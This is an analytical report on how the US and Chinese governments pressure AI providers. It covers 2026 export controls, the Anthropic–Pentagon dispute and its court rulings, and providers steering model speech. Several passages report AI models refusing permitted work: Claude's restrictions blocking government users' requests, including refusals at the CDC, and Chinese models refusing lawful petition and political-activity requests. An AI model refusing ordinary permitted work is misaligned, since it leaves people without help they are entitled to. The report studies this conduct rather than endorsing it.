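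TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic described these commitments partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded under pressure. But during the negotiations its newest product was off the market and it was preparing to go public, which must have made a long dispute unattractive.

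### OpenAI's limited preview

Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, not because they wanted more control over the industry.

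The preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5. About 20 customers got access, none of whom OpenAI named. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But according to The Information, Altman had told his staff the day before the preview began that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

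These descriptions imply different amounts of government power, because an official who approves each customer can exclude anyone, while one who receives a list of customers may only be able to object to some of them. Altman's memo probably describes the preview more accurately, because he was explaining the preview to his employees and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role.

OpenAI complied with the request but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company expected cooperation to be the quickest way to a general release. OpenAI executives told reporters that the company also had no rules to follow, because the framework Trump had ordered did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

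The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI announced that night that it would put the model on general release on 9 July, and it did so on schedule.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had spoken of a green light from US government leaders. The official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait, though the company evidently did.

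Altman was more positive after the launch. He told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that he also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". If the changes fixed real weaknesses, the delay may have made the model safer. But Altman also had a reason to praise the officials, because he would need their goodwill for the next release.

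### The unpublished framework

In early July the government was negotiating with AI companies over standards, timelines and who could access new models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). An official said on 3 August that the framework was final. Companies reviewed it at the White House the next day and agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. The public knows about it mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

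Those people told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A developer whose closed model ranks fifth in the world might not know whether the model qualifies. The executive order allows the developer to ask the government, but it would then depend on the judgment of officials who use secret tests.

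The framework reportedly has stricter rules for handling the models. During the 30-day review, they must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logging and limits on which employees can use them. These precautions protect developers as well as the public, because anyone who stole the weights from a government computer could run the model without any safeguards.

Open-weight models are exempt, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' sources also said that nothing in the framework should restrict open models after their release. This is good news for anyone worried about gatekeepers, since the government will not use this scheme to control the main alternative to hosted models.

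The exemption is harder to defend as a security policy. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for hosted ones. One reply is that most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to seek the US government's approval. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." This argument doesn't explain why American developers of open models should be exempt.

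The exemption could also help Chinese competitors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese models. The government still has other ways to restrict these models, including trade blacklists and rules for the American companies that host them.

The list of trusted partners is also secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not know who was on it. By September, membership was highly sought after in corporate America, but companies were confused about how the programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The confusion matters commercially because a bank that gets a model a month before its competitors can fix its systems sooner, and perhaps build new products sooner too.

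A rejected company has little legal recourse under the executive order. Like most such orders, it states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. The company might still sue under another law or the Constitution, but it would first have to find out that it had been rejected and by whom.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, including which models it covered and who had access to the text. No published version seems to have appeared by early December.

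### What foreign users and allied governments could get

People outside the United States lost access to two frontier models in June and had to wait for a third. The restrictions were short, but they came with no warning, and allied countries got no better treatment than rivals.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Small group of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
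| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations and their foreign employees | About 20 approved customers |
| From early July | General public worldwide from 1 July | US organisations first, with talks about foreign partners | Wider preview from 8 July, general release on 9 July |

The approved list included foreign employees, so a German engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, but a German power company could not. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when its remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could regain access.

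The directive made no exception for friendly governments. As written, it barred British staff at the UK's AI Security Institute from using Fable 5, even though the institute had helped test the model's safeguards before launch. OpenAI's partnerships with six governments, including France and Japan, did not guarantee them early access to GPT-5.6 either, because the White House had a say over who joined the preview.

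Foreign users could still use Anthropic's older models, GPT-5.5 and open-weight Chinese models throughout the restrictions. A translation agency in Lisbon would barely have noticed the change, but a security team there had more to lose, because Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The August framework may not make access more predictable for allies. Under the executive order, agencies should help American authorities and infrastructure operators get covered models, but the order has no equivalent provision for foreign governments. According to Conner, it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevented developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, allied safety institutes that used to test models before release might have to wait until the Americans finish.

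### Whether this amounts to licensing

For 18 days in June, Lutnick's letter imposed a US licensing requirement on two AI models. People disagree about whether the rest of the system amounts to de facto licensing, in which review is legally voluntary but companies do not release their models until the government consents.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the US government now has a say over who gets new models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration's measures together let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when companies can release them, though no single measure created a licensing system. He says the export controls on Anthropic make the system work, because every other developer now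 knows what may happen to a company that displeases the government.

Conner worries most about what officials could do in secret. Before an election, they could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's because his family had invested in the competitor, or demand changes to what a model says as a condition of releasing it. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner gives no evidence that any has happened. But outsiders could not easily rule them out while the list and the rules remain secret.

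He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic took a similar position in its protest against the June directive, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

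Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, also complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* focuses on Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. It argues that if developers cannot release their best models until officials approve the list of partners, the government has gained power over distribution without legislation.

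Defenders of the administration can point out that the restrictions ended quickly. Anthropic had both models back in less than three weeks, and OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days. The White House said in June that it had no plan to impose export controls on other AI companies. Officials were also responding to a danger the developers themselves had described, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already chosen to limit access to their best hacking tools.

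Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI cooperated willingly. According to Axios' source, it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models, so the directive can't have been its only reason for cooperating. But OpenAI may have been willing to show officials a new model without wanting to keep it from customers. Altman publicly called the launch restrictions "Bad news", and OpenAI accepted them two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, to withdraw its newest models. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was afraid, but it makes the company's consent weak evidence that the process was voluntary.

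On 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI could each offer their strongest model only to a short list of customers that the government had approved. Anthropic was under a binding order and OpenAI had received only a request, but this legal difference had no practical effect on customers who were on neither list.

The system did not cover the whole industry. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released updated models the week GPT-5.6 came out, and Axios mentioned no government restrictions on either. Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, according to Fortune (2026). The government's power over releases seems to have applied mainly to a few closed models with unusual hacking skills. That is much less than control over AI in general, although customers also have the fewest substitutes for those models.

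"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public. It is harder to say whether the term fits the August framework, because outsiders don't know how long reviews take or what happens when a developer disagrees with officials who want a delay. The White House claims that the choice rests with the companies. OpenAI could have tested that claim in June but decided to wait. If a company released a covered model over the government's objections and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

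## When a government can coerce an AI provider

OpenAI did what officials asked in June, but four months earlier Anthropic had refused a demand from the Pentagon. The dispute that followed is the fullest test so far of a government's power over an AI provider. One court struck down part of the government's response, and another upheld a different part.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the relationship broke down.

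Anthropic gave military users more freedom than ordinary customers, including permission to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. But its terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted these terms for a long time, and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

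In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law did not reassure him.

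The Pentagon thought a private company should not limit what an elected government's armed forces may lawfully do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. If so, officers might have had to wait for the company's permission in an emergency. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

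On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, which would bar or limit its use in government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

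Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a step that *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls unprecedented.

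### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, one relied on a 2018 law that applies across federal procurement and sends disputes directly to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington. The other relied on a narrower law about Pentagon supplies. Anthropic challenged that designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

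Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August, she ruled for the company on almost every claim. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without those statements.

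The evidence of motive came largely from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and the Pentagon complained in its four-page risk memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that the rejected contract term would have been reason enough to act. But the bans had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and Lin found no record of a supply chain concern before the dispute became public.

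Lin was also unconvinced that Anthropic posed a threat. The Pentagon had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on military systems, and the government offered no evidence to rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

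The law behind this designation concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as covering covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insisted on its contract terms. The Pentagon had also failed to tell Congress, as the law requires, what milder measures it had considered, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

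Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

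Four weeks later, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation. The 2018 law does not mention an adversary. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the system to deny or disrupt its use. The case therefore depended largely on whether manipulation requires bad intent.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that this turns a defence against foreign spies into leverage in contract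 negotiations.

The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found real grounds for concern about Claude. It said restrictions Anthropic had built into the model had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation overseas. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

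The majority also rejected the free speech claim that had persuaded Lin. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation. It also thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Both courts accepted that judges should defer to officials on national security, but the majority deferred much more. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks.

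Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the same law as a measure against "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

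The majority was right that a model can fail soldiers without any sabotage. Claude's training leads it to refuse some requests, and a model that Anthropic can't reach may still refuse. But the evidence that this had endangered the military was weak. The refusals described in Lin's order happened at the Centers for Disease Control, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The government also conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so any risk from unpredictability also applies to models from suppliers that accept every Pentagon term.

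The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order remain blocked, so a company that makes parts for fighter jets may still use Claude to run its payroll.

In practice, that company may decide not to take the risk. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Keeping Claude away from military work while using it elsewhere takes effort, and a contractor that makes a mistake could lose its main customer. A limited ban could therefore have much of the effect of the wider order that Lin struck down.

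On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

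### When giving in is cheaper

The threat to Anthropic was coercive because it extended far beyond the contract, to other agencies and to private companies that had no part in the dispute. A customer who only ends a contract is not coercing the seller. A simple model helps explain when such a threat works.

A provider that cares about its losses will comply when it expects refusing to cost more than complying. Let q be the chance that the government carries out its threat. Let G be the yearly profit the provider makes from selling to the government, and suppose it would lose this for two years, because courts rarely force a government to buy. Let D be the yearly profit from other sales that the government can block, for instance by withholding a licence or frightening contractors. A court lifts the block after T years, but by then a share r of those customers has moved to rivals and stays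 away for two more years. The expected loss from refusing is

L = q × [2G + D × (T + 2r)].

The provider complies if L is greater than C, the harm to the provider from complying. C includes the loss of customers and employees who would leave in protest, and the further demands that complying might invite.

In this invented example, complying would cost a provider $400 million. The provider makes $100 million a year from the government and $400 million from other sales that the government could block. The chance that the government carries out its threat is 50%. A court would take six months to lift the block, and a quarter of the customers would have moved to rivals by then. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

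| Hypothetical case | Expected loss from refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $300 million | Refuses |
| Profit from the government rises to $250 million a year | $450 million | Complies |
| Sales that depend on a licence rise, so the government can block $1 billion a year | $600 million | Complies |
| The court takes two years | $600 million | Complies |
| Rivals keep three-quarters of the customers | $500 million | Complies |
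| No rival takes the customers | $200 million | Refuses |

Slow courts make a government's threat much stronger even when the provider always wins its case, and the threat is stronger still if the provider might lose. Rivals make a threat more expensive for the provider and also more believable, because a government that can easily replace a supplier gives up little by punishing it. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

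The provider must also believe that complying will end the danger, so a government that keeps changing its demands weakens its own threats. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the government will impose the same penalty even if the provider gives in. Complying then reduces the risk by only 30 percentage points. With the two-year court case, complying would cost $400 million and avoid an expected loss of $360 million, so the provider would refuse after all.

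Anthropic's situation in February resembled the case with large blocked sales. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year in revenue, but the company told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of the contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the dispute.

Anthropic refused anyway. It said that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which suggests that it saw great harm in complying (a large C). It may also have expected the courts to help. We can't use the model to tell these explanations apart, and anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by saying that C must have been large. The model is more useful for predicting how the same company will respond to different threats. In June, for example, Anthropic immediately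 obeyed the Commerce Department's directive against its two newest AI models. That order affected a much larger part of its business. It was also legally binding, so defying it could have led to prosecution.

The courts did a great deal to limit the damage. Lin's first order arrived before most customers had left, and she attributed the company's continued growth partly to that protection. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, because it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military decisions during a war. It promised to hurry, but its ruling came 200 days after Anthropic sued, and a small company might not have survived that long.

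A threat against one company also affects companies that are never threatened. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and Anthropic argued that the case mattered to every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A contractor that watched the dispute may now assign a higher value to q and drop an awkward contract term before anyone asks it to.

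### Why OpenAI signed

The Pentagon had a replacement within hours of its break with Anthropic, when OpenAI announced that it had agreed to provide AI for classified work.

OpenAI's stated reasons were that the armed forces needed strong AI models and that it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the AI industry. It opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company. OpenAI also said it shared the objections to domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but had a better way to enforce limits on them. Its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety systems, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved in the work.

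Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his employees that later leaked. His objection had some substance, although he was a competitor who had just lost a customer. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard, and the two companies disagreed partly over whether the law was a sufficient limit. Altman conceded a few days later that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI amended the contract to make the limits on domestic surveillance more explicit.

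If OpenAI's protections are as strong as it claims, the Pentagon could have accepted similar limits from Anthropic and avoided the dispute. If they are weaker, the government got what it wanted by changing suppliers. Either way, OpenAI's decision made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. Some OpenAI employees saw the danger and joined Google employees in filing a court brief supporting Anthropic.

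### The legal powers a state can use

Governments can pressure AI providers through means other than their own purchases. They have already used the most important of these against companies or their customers.

| Power | What a government can do with it | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop buying from a provider and keep its products out of contractors' government work | The Pentagon excluded Claude in March 2026 |
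| Export control | Require a licence before foreigners can receive a product | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Emergency production law | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators in March 2020 |
| Sanctions | Forbid companies to deal with a named person or organisation | The US sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025 |
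| Secret orders | Demand data or help and forbid the company to reveal it | The US made Yahoo hand over users' communications in 2008 |

Emergency production law may be the least certain of these when applied to AI models. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, but Hegseth threatened to go much further and make Anthropic supply Claude without the two bans. US regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not normally supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied Claude on those terms. The government could have answered that the bans existed only in the contract, as Anthropic told Lin's court, so the Pentagon was asking for the same model on different terms. Hegseth never carried out the threat, and no court has settled the question.

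Secrecy also makes a provider easier to coerce. Customers can't leave in protest over an order they don't know about, so the provider loses less business by complying. Secrecy also keeps the press and other companies from helping a provider that wants to resist. Yahoo went to court in 2007 to resist a demand for its users' communications, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost and complied, and the public did not see most of the documents until 2014. An AI provider holds its users' conversations, which often contain more about their work and plans than their emails do.

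Unlike the Pentagon's ban, sanctions and export controls can cut off a provider's customers directly. The provider may have no dispute with the government, but it must either drop the customer or risk heavy penalties, and few companies will take that risk to keep one customer.

### China's hold over its providers

A Chinese AI company has less room to refuse than Anthropic had. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Since 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In the model, nearly all of such a company's domestic business would count as D, because the company needs the state's permission to operate.

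The Chinese government has coerced companies much larger than most AI developers. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share offering in history, by the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, shortly after it listed its shares in New York against their wishes. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. Neither company could expect an independent court to suspend the measures quickly.

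A Chinese AI provider that wanted to refuse a government order would have few ways to defend itself. But these cases don't prove that the government dictates every decision at China's AI companies. Officials had grounds for concern about Ant's lending and Didi's handling of personal data, and Chinese leaders deny that they require companies to spy abroad.

Foreign customers can protect themselves better from government pressure on Chinese AI providers than on American ones, because many of the best Chinese models have open weights. A hospital in Brazil that runs its own copy of Moonshot's Kimi won't lose it if Beijing punishes the company, though Beijing could stop Moonshot from publishing its next model.

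### Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and Nayara

Two disputes in 2025 showed how one government's sanctions can affect a technology company's customers in another country. Both involved Microsoft's email and office software rather than AI models, but the company sells hosted AI through the same cloud business and under the same laws.

The first involved the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Trump responded with sanctions, first against the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

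Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements are consistent with the report about Khan, since the court could keep its service while one man lost his account. Microsoft declined to explain exactly how the disconnection happened, so outsiders could not tell how much of the decision was Microsoft's.

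In response, the court decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source product from Germany. Microsoft had meanwhile promised European customers that it would challenge any order to suspend their cloud services in court. That would help if judges acted quickly, but a customer could still be without email or an AI model while the case was pending.

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's state oil company Rosneft owns about 49%. Days later, Nayara's employees lost access to their Microsoft email and messaging. Nayara said Microsoft had acted without notice, even though Nayara had paid for its licences and neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. Microsoft said it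 was in talks with the European Commission about keeping Nayara's service running.

An American company had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer in India. Microsoft probably had good reason to be cautious, because it does far more business in Europe than with Nayara, and sanctions law is so complicated that the safest legal advice is often to disconnect the customer first. But the quick reversal suggests that the suspension went further than the law required. Nayara could also turn to a court in a country whose market Microsoft values, while a refinery in a small, poor country might have waited much longer to be reconnected.

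### When officials ask without an order

Officials often try to get what they want without using any of these powers. They apply informal pressure by making requests or threats without a legal order, which US lawyers call jawboning. This worked on OpenAI in June, when the company limited the release of GPT-5.6, but it was less successful in December.

Early that month The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency reportedly wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found using AI. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

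The NSA had a serious argument that a method for breaking widely used encryption could expose bank transfers and military communications long before anyone could replace the systems that protect them. But the NSA's job also includes breaking codes, so it might want to keep a weakness secret that everyone else would want to fix. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few companies.

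On 5 December the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). It did not announce the pause that the NSA had reportedly asked for. The companies had restricted access to their findings, which gave the NSA some of the secrecy it may have wanted, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

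The model may help explain the difference. A company that paused research could lose its lead in an important field, whereas OpenAI's delay in June lasted less than two weeks. The June request also came soon after the directive against Anthropic, which made any implied threat easy to believe. As far as the public knows, the NSA's request came with no comparable penalty. By answering together, the companies also made it harder for officials to reward one for agreeing while the other held out.

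The NSA still has some influence over both companies because it helps review new models for the government, and both will want those reviews to go smoothly. An unexplained delay to either company's next release would be a reason to ask whether the company was being punished for its refusal.

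## Whether control of AI systems gives control of speech

Officials who can delay an AI company's next model may also want to change what its current models say. A government that wanted to suppress a story once had to pressure many newspapers and broadcasters, but a few AI companies now answer questions for hundreds of millions of people. Those companies can clearly steer what their models say about politics, but it is much less certain how much this changes what people believe.

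### Where a provider can change an answer

A provider can shape a model's answers at five points. It chooses the text the model first learns from. It then trains the model further on answers that people preferred or that fit written guidelines. Once the model is in use, the provider usually puts hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of each user's message. It can also use separate filters to block a question or an answer, and it can ban the user.

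The times in this table are rough.

| Point of control | How fast a provider can change it | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, since it usually means training a new model | The developer, and outsiders only if it publishes the data |
| Later training on preferred answers | Days to weeks | The developer, though outsiders can compare answers before and after |
| Hidden instructions | Minutes | The provider, unless it publishes them or a user gets the model to reveal them |
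| Filters | Minutes for a list of banned words, longer for a new AI classifier | Users may notice a blocked answer but can't see the rule |
| Account bans | Immediately | The banned user, who may never learn the reason |

Changes to a model's training data are the slowest to make and have the deepest effect on what it can say. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) points out that a model can't describe an event that was missing from its training data unless someone supplies the information later. Hidden instructions and filters take almost no effort to change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact, so the information is available again once the provider removes them.

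In 2025, a few lines of hidden instructions twice changed how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, handled political subjects. In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. On 14 May, someone changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects.

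xAI said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in breach of its policies, according to IT-Online. Whoever made it had got round the company's review process, and xAI did not name the person, Neowin reported. The company began publishing Grok's instructions and promised extra checks and a team to watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July, after xAI told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Hitler.

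People noticed the May change within hours because Grok was posting in public and kept raising the same odd subject. If someone had instructed it to be slightly kinder to one politician in private chats, the change might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the instructions makes such changes harder to hide, and in 2025 xAI and Anthropic were among the few large developers to publish theirs, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. But readers have to trust that the published text is the one in use, and it doesn't cover the training or the filters.

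### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

China offers the best evidence of how far a state can control speech through AI, because its law requires AI companies to restrict political content and researchers abroad can test the results. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, and asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

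When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers to about 22% of the questions, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models whose accuracy Pan and Xu measured. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

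Pan and Xu used 30 less sensitive questions from the same set to check whether Chinese models were simply worse or more cautious in general. The gap between the two groups shrank, which makes censorship the most likely explanation, although they warn that their study can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more precise test on newer models. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government, which were Chinese, foreign or invented. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign country and 29% of those about an invented place. Moonshot's Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian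 city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

The models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, compared with 42% of requests that only criticised one. This resembles older Chinese censorship of social media, which often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could bring crowds together. Still, 42% is a high refusal rate for harmless criticism. Confusion does not explain it, because the models usually classified the requests correctly when Liu and colleagues asked them to. A developer that risks punishment only for allowing too much has good reason to be overcautious.

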